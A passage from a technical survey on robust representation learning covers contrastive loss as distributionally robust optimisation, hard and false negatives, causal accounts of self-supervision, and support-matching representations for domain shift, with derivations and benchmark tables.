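Theoretical work also usually assumes a single augmentation strength for all classes. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) bounds the expected gap between training and test loss using the *group diameter*, the farthest that an augmentation can move an input. A larger diameter does more to prevent overfitting but moves the training data further from the original distribution. The best balance may differ between classes such as cars and wheels, but a bound on the average loss does not show this.

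### The worst case over classes

If each class counts as a group in the sense of Group DRO, the worst-case objective is the highest class loss $\max_k L_k(f)$. Augmentation minimises $\sum_k p_k L_k(f)$, with the losses measured on transformed images. It changes the images within each class but leaves the class shares $p_k$ as they were, so a class with a high loss receives no extra weight. In the results of Kirichenko and colleagues, moving from mild to strong cropping raises average accuracy by

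$$0.95\times 2.52-0.05\times 5.18\approx 2.1$$

percentage points. The 50 harmed classes were already harder than the others under mild cropping, and strong cropping widens the gap from 16 to 24 points. Random cropping therefore doesn't approximate a worst case over classes, and at this strength it favours the classes that were already doing better. (These figures are averages over 50 classes, so they do not establish what happens to the single worst one.)

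Training on the highest-loss crop of each image would probably not help either. For a car, that crop may well show only a wheel, and worst-of-$k$ training would then use it more often. Searching over transformations is a separate problem from searching over classes, and solving the first can make the second harder.

Adding examples to groups that have too few is a more direct remedy. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 synthetic images, balanced by sex and age, to a training set of real medical images. It measured performance with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. Adding the synthetic images to the full set of real ones raised the average score over ten subgroups from 0.78 to 0.85 and the worst subgroup's score from 0.17 to 0.33. Balancing the groups by discarding some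 of the real images instead raised the worst score only to 0.20 and lowered the average to 0.73.

General-purpose augmentation is not designed for this, and it can have little effect on the worst group. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.8% with ERM and 83.9% with RandAugment. Group DRO did not help either, at 83.5%.

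In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analyse augmentation that gives every combination of group and label the same number of examples, and point out that it need not offer the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Their method learns how many synthetic examples to add to each combination by minimising the estimated disparity between groups, subject to a limit on the loss of accuracy. The least favourable weights described earlier are also often unequal.

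## Contrastive learning as a worst case over negative examples

The usual loss for contrastive learning contains a maximum over distributions, even though the training procedure has no added search. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that minimising this loss amounts to DRO over the distribution of negative examples. They infer that contrastive learning has built-in robustness. How much robustness follows from the proof depends on what the distributions in the uncertainty set describe.

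### The maximum inside the InfoNCE loss

The contrastive loss introduced earlier goes by the name *InfoNCE*. As before, $z$ and $z^+$ represent two views of an image, with $z$ now called the *anchor*, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Each negative $z^-$ comes from a distribution $P_-$, usually uniform over the training images, and the similarity $s$ is usually the cosine of the angle between two representations, which lies between −1 and 1. Wu and colleagues write the loss as

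$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,z^+)}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_{z^-\sim P_-}\big[e^{s(z,z^-)/\tau}\big]}\right].$$

Splitting the logarithm and multiplying by $\tau$ gives two terms:

$$\tau\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(z,z^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{z^-\sim P_-}e^{s(z,z^-)/\tau}\Big].$$

The first term falls when the two views of an image become more similar, and the second rises when the anchor becomes more similar to the negatives. To find the maximum in the second term, fix an anchor and define the reweighted distribution

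$$Q^*(z^-)=\frac{P_-(z^-)\,e^{s(z,z^-)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{P_-}\big[e^{s(z,z^-)/\tau}\big].$$

For any other reweighting $Q$ of the negatives, the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_-)-\tfrac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_Q[s]+\log Z.$$

The left side is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q=Q^*$. Multiplying by $\tau$ and rearranging therefore yields the variational formula

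$$\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{P_-}\big[e^{s/\tau}\big]=\max_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[s]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_-)\Big\}.$$

This is the earlier formula for $A_\tau$ with similarities in place of group losses. An opponent shifts weight towards the negatives most similar to the anchor, subject to a penalty of $\tau$ per unit of KL divergence.

Many definitions of the contrastive loss, including the one in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), also have the positive pair in the denominator. The opponent can then put weight on the positive view as well. This makes little difference when many negatives are about as similar to the anchor as the positive view is.

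### How the temperature limits the reweighting

Suppose an anchor has two equally common negatives with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1. The plain average is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.9. The table shows the opponent's best choice at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Weights on the two negatives | Expected similarity | KL divergence | Value of the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.97% and 0.03% | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
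| 0.5 | 83% and 17% | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 69% and 31% | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

As with $A_\tau$, the term moves from near the maximum towards the plain average as the temperature rises.

Wu and colleagues start from a hard limit, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_-)\le\eta$, and obtain the temperature as the Lagrange multiplier that enforces it. They approximate the relation between the two as

$$\tau\approx\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{P_-}[s]}{2\eta}}.$$

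The similarities in the example have a variance of 0.16, so a temperature of 1 corresponds to a radius of about 0.08, close to the true 0.07. At a temperature of 0.1 the formula gives a radius of 8, although no reweighting of two equally common negatives can exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$. The approximation is accurate only when the temperature is high relative to the spread of the similarities.

Ordinary training uses a fixed temperature, which penalizes reweighting of the negative examples instead of limiting it. The resulting radius differs between anchors and changes as the encoder learns. *Not All Semantics are Created Equal* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) fixes the radius instead and learns a separate temperature for each anchor.

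The opponent can also reweight only the negatives in the current batch. If each batch contained two random draws from the pair above, they would be the same negative half the time, and at a temperature of 0.1 the term would average 0.67 instead of 0.83. Small batches therefore weaken the worst case. Qiu and colleagues compensate by keeping a running estimate for each anchor across batches.

### What Wu and colleagues infer about sampling bias

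Because contrastive learning uses no labels, some of the negatives for an image of a dog will be other dogs. These are *false negatives*, and the resulting gap between the negatives a method draws and those it should draw is called *sampling bias*. Wu and colleagues argue that the worst-case form protects against this bias. Let $Q_{\text{ideal}}$ contain only images from other classes. If $Q_{\text{ideal}}$ lies within the radius $\eta$, the anchor's expected similarity to true negatives cannot exceed the worst case, so making the worst case small also makes that similarity small.

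With many classes, $Q_{\text{ideal}}$ is close to $P_-$. If there are $K$ equally common classes, removing the anchor's class multiplies the weight of every other image by $K/(K-1)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_{\text{ideal}}\,\|\,P_-)=\log\frac{K}{K-1},$$

which is 0.105 for ten classes and 0.010 for a hundred. The temperature has to be low enough for the radius to reach this value. But Wu and colleagues also prove a bound for a finite number $N$ of negatives, and its error term grows as the temperature falls, so they expect the best temperature to lie in between.

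The bound is too loose to find that temperature. With 256 negatives, a temperature of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the error term is about 3.8 even for a single fixed encoder, while the quantity it bounds always lies between −2 and 2.

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues compared SimCLR, a standard contrastive method from 2020, with two methods designed to handle sampling bias. One corrects for false negatives, and the other also favours hard negatives. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen representations and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes.

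| Method | CIFAR-10, temperature 0.5 | CIFAR-10, tuned | STL-10, temperature 0.5 | STL-10, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.1% | 92.2% | 81.1% | 87.9% |
| Correction for false negatives | 92.0% | 92.1% | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Correction and hard negatives | 92.1% | 92.1% | 87.4% | 87.5% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.2 improved SimCLR by nearly seven points on STL-10, and the special methods then had almost no advantage over it. Wu and colleagues also used the CIFAR-10 labels to control how many false negatives remained. The best temperature was lower when they kept more false negatives, as expected from the argument about the radius.

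As a further check, they replaced the second term of the loss with its high-temperature approximation, the mean similarity plus the variance divided by $2\tau$. This reached 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 87.2% on STL-10, slightly below tuned InfoNCE. In this approximation, the worst case acts as a penalty on uneven similarities to the negatives.

### A less extreme weighting

Wu and colleagues also see two weaknesses in the worst-case weights. The weights concentrate on the very hardest negatives, although the most informative ones often lie elsewhere among the most similar fifth, and a single outlier can dominate. Their modified loss, ADNCE, multiplies each negative's contribution by a bell-shaped factor centred on a chosen similarity $\mu$:

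$$w(s)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{(s-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Together with the original factor $e^{s/\tau}$, this gives a weight that peaks at $s=\mu+\sigma^2/\tau$. For CIFAR-10 they list $\mu=0.7$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\tau=0.4$, so the peak is at about 1.3, beyond the largest possible cosine similarity. As the formula stands, the hardest negative still gets the most weight, but the weights rise less steeply above 0.7.

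ADNCE's gains over a tuned temperature are small. It reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and 88.0% on STL-10, about the same as tuned SimCLR in the table above. On seven tests of sentence similarity with the language model BERT, the average correlation with human ratings was 76.3 at the default temperature, 76.8 after tuning and 77.0 with ADNCE. On four graph datasets, ADNCE improved accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 points over a tuned temperature. Wu and colleagues also report faster convergence.

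All of these experiments test robustness to a flaw in how negatives are chosen. They train and test on the same kind of data, so they do not measure accuracy under distribution shift.

### Which shifts the maximum covers

The complete objective shows where the worst case applies:

$$\min_{\text{encoder}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z^+)}\Big[-s(z,z^+)+\max_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{z^-\sim Q}[s(z,z^-)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_-)\big\}\Big].$$

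The maximum is inside an ordinary average over anchors. Here $Q$ supplies only the images with which the encoder compares each anchor, whereas in the worst-case objective for distribution shift it supplies the inputs that the model classifies. Suppose 3% of the anchors are dim and have a loss of 2, while the others have a loss of 0.5. The objective is then 0.545, and no choice of $Q$ raises the dim anchors' weight above 3%.

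$Q$ also cannot add sketches to training data that contain none, because it only reweights existing examples. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore warns that the set of negative distributions may not match the semantic shift of interest.

Contrastive learning still averages the similarity of positive pairs over random views, so the limits of random augmentation discussed earlier apply to this average. The next section considers a worst case over views instead.

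The same kind of maximum appears in ordinary classification. If a classifier gives class $k$ the score $a_k$, the cross-entropy loss for an example of class $y$ is

$$-a_y+\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{a_k}=-a_y+\log K+\max_q\Big\{\sum_k q_k a_k-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{uniform})\Big\}.$$

ERM with cross-entropy thus contains a worst case over weights on the classes. A maximum gives robustness only to changes in what it ranges over, so this loss, which is the usual one for training image classifiers, does not protect them from tilted cameras.

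Masked word prediction also uses cross-entropy, so its maximum ranges over candidate words rather than training examples. Reconstructing hidden image patches with a squared error involves no such maximum.

Self-supervised methods can learn good features without a worst case over negatives. Some compare views of the same image and use no negatives. To keep the encoder from giving every image the same representation, they either train a student network to predict a teacher's outputs or penalise correlations between the numbers in a representation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why these methods succeed. Qiu and colleagues compared one of them, VICReg, with SimCLR, which uses negatives. VICReg scored higher on CIFAR-10 (89.0% compared with 88.7%) and iNaturalist (93.0% compared with 91.5%), but lower on a version of CIFAR-10 with very uneven class sizes (75.1%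 compared with 77.1%).

### When the hardest negative belongs to the same class

The argument about sampling bias has another difficulty. Suppose the anchor is a dog and its three equally common negatives are another dog, a cat and a car, with similarities to the anchor of 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The ideal distribution would give the other dog zero weight and the cat and the car a weight of one half each. Its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is $\log 1.5\approx0.41$.

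At a temperature of 0.2, the worst-case distribution has a divergence of 0.55, so a ball of that radius includes the ideal distribution and the guarantee holds. The expected similarity is 0.25 under the ideal weights and 0.73 under the worst-case weights. But the worst-case weights also determine how strongly each gradient step pushes each negative away. They are 81% for the other dog, 18% for the cat and 1% for the car, so the step mostly separates two dogs. At a temperature of 1, the other dog's weight falls to 46%, but the radius shrinks to 0.05 and the ball no longer includes the ideal distribution.

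Wu and colleagues recommend a lower temperature when there are more false negatives, so that the set includes the ideal distribution. Qiu and colleagues give the opposite advice. They recommend a higher temperature for anchors with many similar images, such as a kitten in a basket, so that training does not push related images apart. For rarer subjects, such as the architectural details of a bridge, they recommend a lower temperature.

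Both views have experimental support, but Wu and colleagues varied a single temperature for the whole dataset, while Qiu and colleagues let the temperature differ between images. On six image datasets, learning individual temperatures improved accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points over the same kind of training with a single temperature. The DRO formula does not settle the disagreement, because it describes the worst-case weights but not whether they are desirable.

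Another option is to correct the weights. Chuang and colleagues (2020) proposed a debiased loss that subtracts an estimate of the repulsion caused by false negatives. *I-Con* (2025) reports that this substantially improves the representations. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) combined the correction with a parameter $\beta$ that controls the emphasis on hard negatives. When they used labels to make the correction accurate, accuracy rose with $\beta$ until it levelled off. When they estimated the correction from augmented views alone, a larger $\beta$ did not always help. They attribute this to the remaining false negatives, which get the most weight when $\beta$ is large.

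Images near the boundary between two classes can also reduce accuracy. In *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) added such images to CIFAR-10 by blending photographs. Accuracy fell, and removing the blended images improved it even though this left fewer training examples. Removing a selected share of difficult examples from four ordinary datasets gave equal or better accuracy. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to images that resemble two classes, which can end up in the wrong cluster during pre-training. They also prove that difficult examples raise an upper bound on the error, though a higher bound does not by itself imply a higher error.

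### Do hard negatives lead to features that transfer?

Emphasising hard negatives could still help indirectly under distribution shift. An encoder can use the colour of the ground to distinguish a cow on grass from a camel on sand, but not from a horse on the same grass. The worst-case weights are larger for the horse, the harder negative, so the encoder has to represent the animal's shape, which remains useful when the cow is on a beach.

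Robinson, Chuang and colleagues give theoretical support for useful features in an idealised case. They let an opponent choose the worst negatives but forbid any from the anchor's class, and they assume that positive pairs always share a class. With unlimited data, the best encoder maps each class $c$ to a single point $v_c$ on a sphere and chooses the points to maximise

$$\sum_c p_c\,\min_{c'\ne c}\|v_c-v_{c'}\|^2,$$

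where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$. Each class thus lies as far as possible from its nearest neighbour. Three equally common classes on a circle would form an equilateral triangle.

They also bound the error of a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class point. For the triangle on a circle of radius 1, an encoder whose loss is within 0.01 of the optimum has an error of at most 2.5%. With 100 classes in a space of at least 99 dimensions, the bound is uninformative unless the loss is within about 0.000025 of the optimum. The bound applies to new images from the training distribution, so it does not cover distribution shift.

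In experiments with SimCLR, their method raised accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.3 points on STL-10. However, in a comparison by Wu and colleagues, SimCLR with a tuned temperature matched the method on STL-10. This makes sense because raising $\beta$ gives more weight to the most similar negatives, much as lowering the temperature does.

Harder negatives can also make an encoder represent some features better and others worse. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, trained encoders on synthetic images that differed in colour, shape and texture. At high temperatures the encoders represented colour well and the other two features poorly. Lower temperatures or harder negatives improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. This shift away from colour would help if colour changed between training and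 use, but it would hurt on a task that depends on colour, such as recognising ripe tomatoes.

A low loss did not indicate which encoder was better either. Across 33 encoders, a lower InfoNCE loss was associated with fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Robinson, Sun and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, an encoder that discards a given feature and one that preserves it can both reach the lowest possible loss.

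Their remedy makes every comparison harder by subtracting a fixed amount from the positive pair's similarity and adding the same amount to each negative pair's similarity. Training on both this loss and the original improved all three features at once. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%.

Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, tested reweighted negatives under an actual distribution shift. They pre-trained encoders on red and blue handwritten digits, using crops and blur to make the views. They then trained a classifier on 69 labelled examples to tell 3s from 5s and tested it on green digits. Their method lowers the temperature for negatives that appear to come from the anchor's colour group, so the encoder has to separate digits by something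 other than colour.

| Pre-training | Accuracy on training colours | Accuracy on green digits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contrastive learning | 88.0% | 78.4% |
| Negatives only from the anchor's colour group | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| Lower temperature within a colour group | 94.5% | 81.9% |
| Standard, with random colour changes in the views | 97.6% | 97.8% |

Adjusting the temperature raised accuracy on green digits by 3.5 points, so a suitable emphasis on hard negatives can help under a shift. But using only negatives from the anchor's colour group lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and adding random colour changes to the positive pairs raised it by 19.4. Lewis and colleagues treat the result with colour changes as an upper limit, because choosing that method requires knowing in advance that colour will change.

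## What makes a learned representation robust to every shift

There is a tension in what the 2021 argument holds about self-supervision. Its fifth premise is that pre-training on unlabelled data extracts features that later tasks will need. But Schölkopf and colleagues also hold that the separate mechanisms of a causal model carry no information about one another. If the input $x$ causes the label $y$, these mechanisms are the two factors of

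$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x),$$

so the distribution of the inputs reveals nothing about the rule that assigns the labels. Unlabelled data contain only inputs, so why should they help?

Suppose a clinic records the dose each patient took but not who recovered. More such records would show how doctors prescribe, but not whether recovery begins at 3 milligrams or at 7. Predicting an illness from its symptoms is different because the label, the illness, causes the inputs. The inputs then follow a mixture, $P(x)=\sum_y P(y)P(x\mid y)$, with one component for each illness. If one illness brings a temperature near 37.5 degrees and another near 39.5, unlabelled temperatures fall into two clusters, and one diagnosed patient from each is enough to label both clusters.

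*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) used this asymmetry to predict when unlabelled data can help, and found support for the prediction in results from three earlier studies. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) still concludes that adding unlabelled data should not help when inputs cause labels but could help otherwise. The survey *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) notes that the causal direction is often unknown, although in medicine it is fairly easy to tell the causes of an illness from its symptoms.

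For images, the causal direction between image and label depends on how the labels were produced. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a writer who is told which digit to write produces images from labels, while a person who names finished images produces labels from images. Annotators labelled many photograph collections in the second way. Self-supervision works well on those photographs, although this causal direction implies that it should be useless. One explanation is that the photographed object causes both the picture and, through the annotator's judgement, the label. Another is that contrastive learning uses more than $P(x)$, because people also supply a list of transformations.

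### How augmentation supplies the missing knowledge

Von Kügelgen, Sharma, Schölkopf and colleagues (2021) give this second explanation in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They note that people use domain knowledge to design the transformations, intending to keep an image's meaning unchanged, and that this is arguably a weak form of supervision.

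Knowing which transformations preserve an image's label reduces the number of possible labelings. There are $2^8=256$ ways to give eight images one of two labels. If the transformations link the images into four pairs, and each pair must share a label, only $2^4=16$ ways remain. This reduction does not depend on how common each image is, so it is compatible with the claim that $P(x)$ is uninformative.

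Von Kügelgen and colleagues also show that the same images can produce very different representations. They rendered scenes with seven kinds of object and trained encoders with SimCLR's loss, changing only how they made the two views. The table shows how often a linear classifier then identified the object, and how much of the variation in background colour the representation explained.

| Views made by | Object identified | Background colour explained |
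|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 14% | 100% |
| Colour distortion | 42% | 1% |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 2% |

When small crops are the only augmentation, background colour is enough to match two views of a scene, and the classifier identifies the object no better than chance. Adding colour distortion makes background colour useless for matching the views.

Their theory divides whatever generates an image into *content*, which the transformations never change, and *style*, which they may change. They study encoders $g$ that minimise

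$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2-H(g(x)),$$

where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are two views and $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the representations are spread out. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this form as the number of negatives grows. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the best encoder keeps all the information about content and does not depend on style in any other way. The proof assumes unlimited data, a representation with as many dimensions as there are content variables, an image that is a smooth and invertible function of content and style, and some chance for every style variable to change.

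When style depends on content, a representation of the content also predicts the style. For example, if cows usually stand on grass, knowing the animal is enough to guess the ground. In simulations, the representation explained 7% of the variation in style when content and style were independent and 80% when content influenced style. The higher figure therefore does not mean that the encoder failed.

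"Content" here means whatever the chosen transformations leave unchanged, which need not be what a later task requires. Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) similarly write in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* that choosing the augmentations implicitly defines what counts as style. The explanation thus accepts the causal objection and attributes the useful knowledge to the designer's choices. It doesn't explain masked prediction, where nobody lists transformations that preserve the label.

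### Two conditions for robustness in every domain

Crops and colour changes never turn a photograph into a sketch, so an encoder trained with these augmentations keeps the medium as part of the content. A classifier trained on photographs may then fail on sketches. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) shows exactly which representations rule out such failures.

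In their setting, each environment is a *domain*, such as photographs or sketches. One party chooses an encoder that turns an input $X$ into a representation $Z$. Another party trains a predictor $h$ on $Z$ in a source domain $D_s$ and uses it in a target domain $D_t$. Several predictors may be equally good in the source, and the measure assumes that the second party picks the one that does worst in the target. This gives the *idealised domain generalisation risk*:

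$$R_{\text{IDG}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_s,D_t}\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H^*_{D_s}}R_h^{D_t}[Y\mid Z]\Big],$$

where $\mathcal H^*_{D_s}$ contains every predictor with the lowest expected loss in the source, and $R_h^{D_t}[Y\mid Z]$ is the expected loss of $h$ in the target. The setting is idealised because the second party has unlimited source data and can choose any function of $Z$.

Suppose dogs and cats are equally common in both photographs and sketches. Four encoders show what can go wrong.

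| What the encoder keeps | Error in the source | Worst error in the other medium |
|---|---|---|
| Species and medium | 0% | 100% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| One code for photographed dogs and sketched cats, another for the rest | 0% | 100% |
| Species only | 0% | 0% |

The first encoder gives sketches codes that never occur among photographs, so nothing in the source constrains the predictions for sketches. The third encoder uses the same codes for photographs and sketches, but with opposite meanings.

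Ruan and colleagues make two main assumptions about the domains:

1. The best prediction for a given input is the same in every domain where that input occurs.
2. Every domain contains the same set of best predictions. If the loss counts errors, this means that every label occurs in every domain.

Under these assumptions and some technical ones, they prove that an encoder is optimal if and only if it solves

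$$\min_{p(z\mid x)} R[Y\mid Z]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{supp}p(z\mid d)=\operatorname{supp}p(z)\ \text{ for every domain } d.$$

$R[Y\mid Z]$ is the lowest expected loss that a single predictor can reach over all domains together, so the representation must still predict the label. The constraint requires the *support*, the set of representations that occur with positive probability, to be the same in every domain.

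The two conditions are sufficient because every code in the target also occurs in the source, where training fixes the right prediction for it. They are necessary because the predictor can be wrong on a code that occurs only in the target. Although the definition averages over pairs of domains, an optimal encoder also minimises the loss in the worst pair, because it does as well in each target as the best predictor with access to the original inputs, and no encoder can do better.

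Many earlier methods train representations to have the same distribution in every domain, which can be too strict. If 90% of the photographs but only 10% of the sketches show dogs, a predictor using such representations must predict "dog" for the same share $q$ of images in both domains. Its error rates are then at least $|0.9-q|$ and $|0.1-q|$, which add up to at least 0.8, so its average error is at least 40%. Matching only the support, which is the set of representations that occur in each domain, allows an error of zero.

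### Why the source domain alone is not enough

The theorem requires data or knowledge from every domain. To show that this requirement is unavoidable, Ruan and colleagues compare encoders chosen from source data with a constant representation, which gives every input the same code. Such an encoder may beat the constant on some targets outside the source's support, but for each of these there are many other targets on which it does worse than the constant.

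Suppose the source contains only photographs, most of them of dogs. With a constant representation, the best predictor always answers "dog". Suppose also that the predictor using the chosen encoder labels a particular sketch "cat". In a possible target domain, 99% of the images are this sketch, labeled "dog", and the other 1% come from the source. There, the constant predictor is wrong at most 1% of the time, and the encoder's predictor at least 99%. This target is permissible because no source example constrains the sketch's label.

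Such a target is contrived, so real sketches need not cause failures. But the result shows that any reason to expect success must come from knowledge about the target. Ruan and colleagues suggest that this may be why domain generalisation methods had struggled to beat ERM on standard benchmarks.

With an encoder trained on all four media in PACS, a classifier fitted in one medium averaged 96.7% accuracy in the others. Accuracy fell to 82.6% when the encoder's training left out the medium used for testing.

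### Why captions work better than crops

Labels from every domain are rarely available, so Ruan and colleagues replace them with augmentations. An augmentation $A$ is a random output that depends on the input, such as a crop or a caption. It must meet two requirements. First, inputs with the same distribution of augmentations must have the same best prediction. Second, the augmentation must be *domain-agnostic*, meaning that every such distribution that occurs in one domain also occurs in all the others.

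Crops meet the first requirement for many tasks but not the second. Every crop of a sketch is a piece of a sketch, so no photograph has the same distribution of crops. An encoder that keeps enough information to predict the crops also keeps information about the medium, which violates the support condition. Captions do much better and are nearly domain-agnostic. "A dog lying on the grass" may describe a photograph or a drawing, although some captions mention that the picture is a sketch.

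With a domain-agnostic augmentation, an encoder is optimal if it maximises the mutual information $I[A;Z]$ while matching supports. Mutual information measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$. This gives a theoretical reason to expect CLIP to learn robust representations, because its contrastive loss matches images with captions and so raises a lower bound on $I[A;Z]$. But the loss has no term that enforces matching supports.

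Ruan and colleagues add one, a *bottleneck* $B$ with weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\text{encoder}}\;-I[A;Z]+\lambda B.$$

They propose two versions. The *contrastive adversarial domain* (CAD) bottleneck penalises information about the domain. For an image with representation $z$ from domain $d$, it gives every image $j$ in the batch a weight $w_j$ proportional to $e^{z_j^\top z}$, with weights that sum to 1, and adds the penalty

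$$-\log\sum_{j:\,d_j\neq d}w_j.$$

If a sketch is so close to other sketches that all other media together get only 10% of the weight, the penalty is 2.3. The penalty falls to about 0.3 when the other media get 75%. This version requires a domain label for each image.

The *entropy* bottleneck uses an estimate of the entropy $H[Z]$ to penalise all information in $Z$ that does not help to predict the augmentation. It needs no domain labels but is stricter, because it also merges different images within a domain when their augmentations have the same distribution.

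### Results with the two objectives

Ruan and colleagues tested the role of augmentation by changing only how they formed positive pairs for the CAD objective. When they paired pictures of the same class from any medium, average accuracy on PACS was 96.7%. With SimCLR's crops and colour changes, it was 61.7%, although accuracy in the source medium was still 90.1%. This comparison overstates the importance of pairing across media, because only the first method uses class labels. When they paired pictures of the same class only within each medium, accuracy was 96.2%. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, pairing only within each collection lowered accuracy more, from 84.7% to 77.5%.

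The pairs need not cross domains often. When 10% of the pairs could come from any domain and the rest stayed within one, accuracy on PACS was 96.6%. A condition on support would suggest this, since it requires a code to occur in each domain but not with any particular frequency.

They also tried the CAD bottleneck on DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks that leave out one domain for testing. They froze CLIP and trained a small network on top of it, using labels from the other domains. DomainBed includes OfficeHome, which has everyday objects in four styles, TerraIncognita, which has animals photographed by automatic cameras, and DomainNet, which has images in six styles.

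| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.6% | 86.7% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 41.3% |
| CAD without CLIP | 78.0% | 87.3% | 67.0% | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| DINO with CAD | 69.6% | 76.1% | 56.9% | 25.9% | 33.6% |
| Large CLIP | 80.7% | 93.7% | 79.6% | 36.9% | 52.8% |
| Large CLIP with CAD | 81.6% | 94.9% | 80.0% | 40.6% | 53.7% |
| Large CLIP with CAD, trained on all domains | 86.8% | 97.2% | 86.3% | 76.5% | 66.7% |

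Most of the improvement over ERM comes from CLIP. The bottleneck adds 1.4 points on average when Ruan and colleagues choose the settings with data from the target domain. When they used only source data, the average gain over the large CLIP model was 0.4 points. They regard choosing with target data as closer to their theory, which requires knowledge of the target, but a user who faces an unknown shift cannot do this.

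Ruan and colleagues see the poor results of DINO, a self-supervised model trained with standard image augmentations, as support for their explanation of CLIP's robustness. But CLIP also learned from 400 million image–text pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of captions. Captions alone are not enough, since CLIP does much worse than ERM on the camera-trap photos in TerraIncognita. This is probably because its training data contained few such photos, as Ruan and colleagues suggest.

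They could not retrain CLIP from scratch with an entropy bottleneck, so they trained an additional network on the public LAION collection of 400 million image–text pairs. Average accuracy over seven shifted versions of ImageNet and related datasets was 50.0% without the bottleneck and 51.3% with it. The original CLIP model scored 52.6%, so the bottleneck recovered about half of the accuracy lost in the additional training.

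### Aligning the worst pair of views

Most contrastive learning on images still uses crops and colour changes. Even if these included the shift that matters, the usual loss would not guarantee robustness to it. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *ArCL*, treat every transformation $A$ as a domain of its own, containing all the training images after $A$ has acted on them. Contrastive learning aligns these domains by minimising

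$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{A,A'}\|f(A(x))-f(A'(x))\|^2,$$

together with a term that keeps the representations spread out. Here $f$ is the encoder.

The alignment loss is an average over random pairs of transformed versions of an image, so it can be small even when the representation fails on a rare transformation. Suppose 99% of the versions have one representation and 1% have another at a distance of 1. A random pair then has different representations with probability $2\times0.99\times0.01\approx0.02$, so the alignment loss is only about 0.02, although the representations in one domain may be useless.

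Zhao and colleagues prove in a simple case that an encoder can have an alignment loss close to zero and still fail in some domain. The input has two independent normal coordinates, the label is the sign of the first, and augmentation multiplies the second by a random normal number. The encoder outputs the sign of the first coordinate unless the second exceeds 10 in absolute value, in which case it outputs 1. Augmentation pushes the second coordinate beyond 10 only about once in 100,000 draws, so the alignment loss is close to zero. But in the domain where the multiplier is always 1,000, the encoder outputs 1 for nearly every input, and no classifier that uses this output can do much better than guessing.

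Their remedy replaces the average over transformations with a maximum:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{AR}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\sup_{A,A'}\|f(A(x))-f(A'(x))\|^2.$$

This loss limits how much the risk of a linear classifier $h$ can vary between domains. If $\mathcal R_A(h)$ is its squared-error risk under transformation $A$, then

$$\sup_{A,A'}\big|\mathcal R_A(h)-\mathcal R_{A'}(h)\big|\le c\,\|h\|\sqrt{\mathcal L_{\text{AR}}(f)},$$

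where $c$ is a constant if the classifier's outputs are bounded. (Zhao and colleagues state the bound without the square root. It is needed when $\mathcal L_{\text{AR}}$ is a squared distance, because a small change in the representation can change the risk in proportion to the distance itself.) They prove a similar bound on the loss from training the best classifier under one transformation and using it under another.

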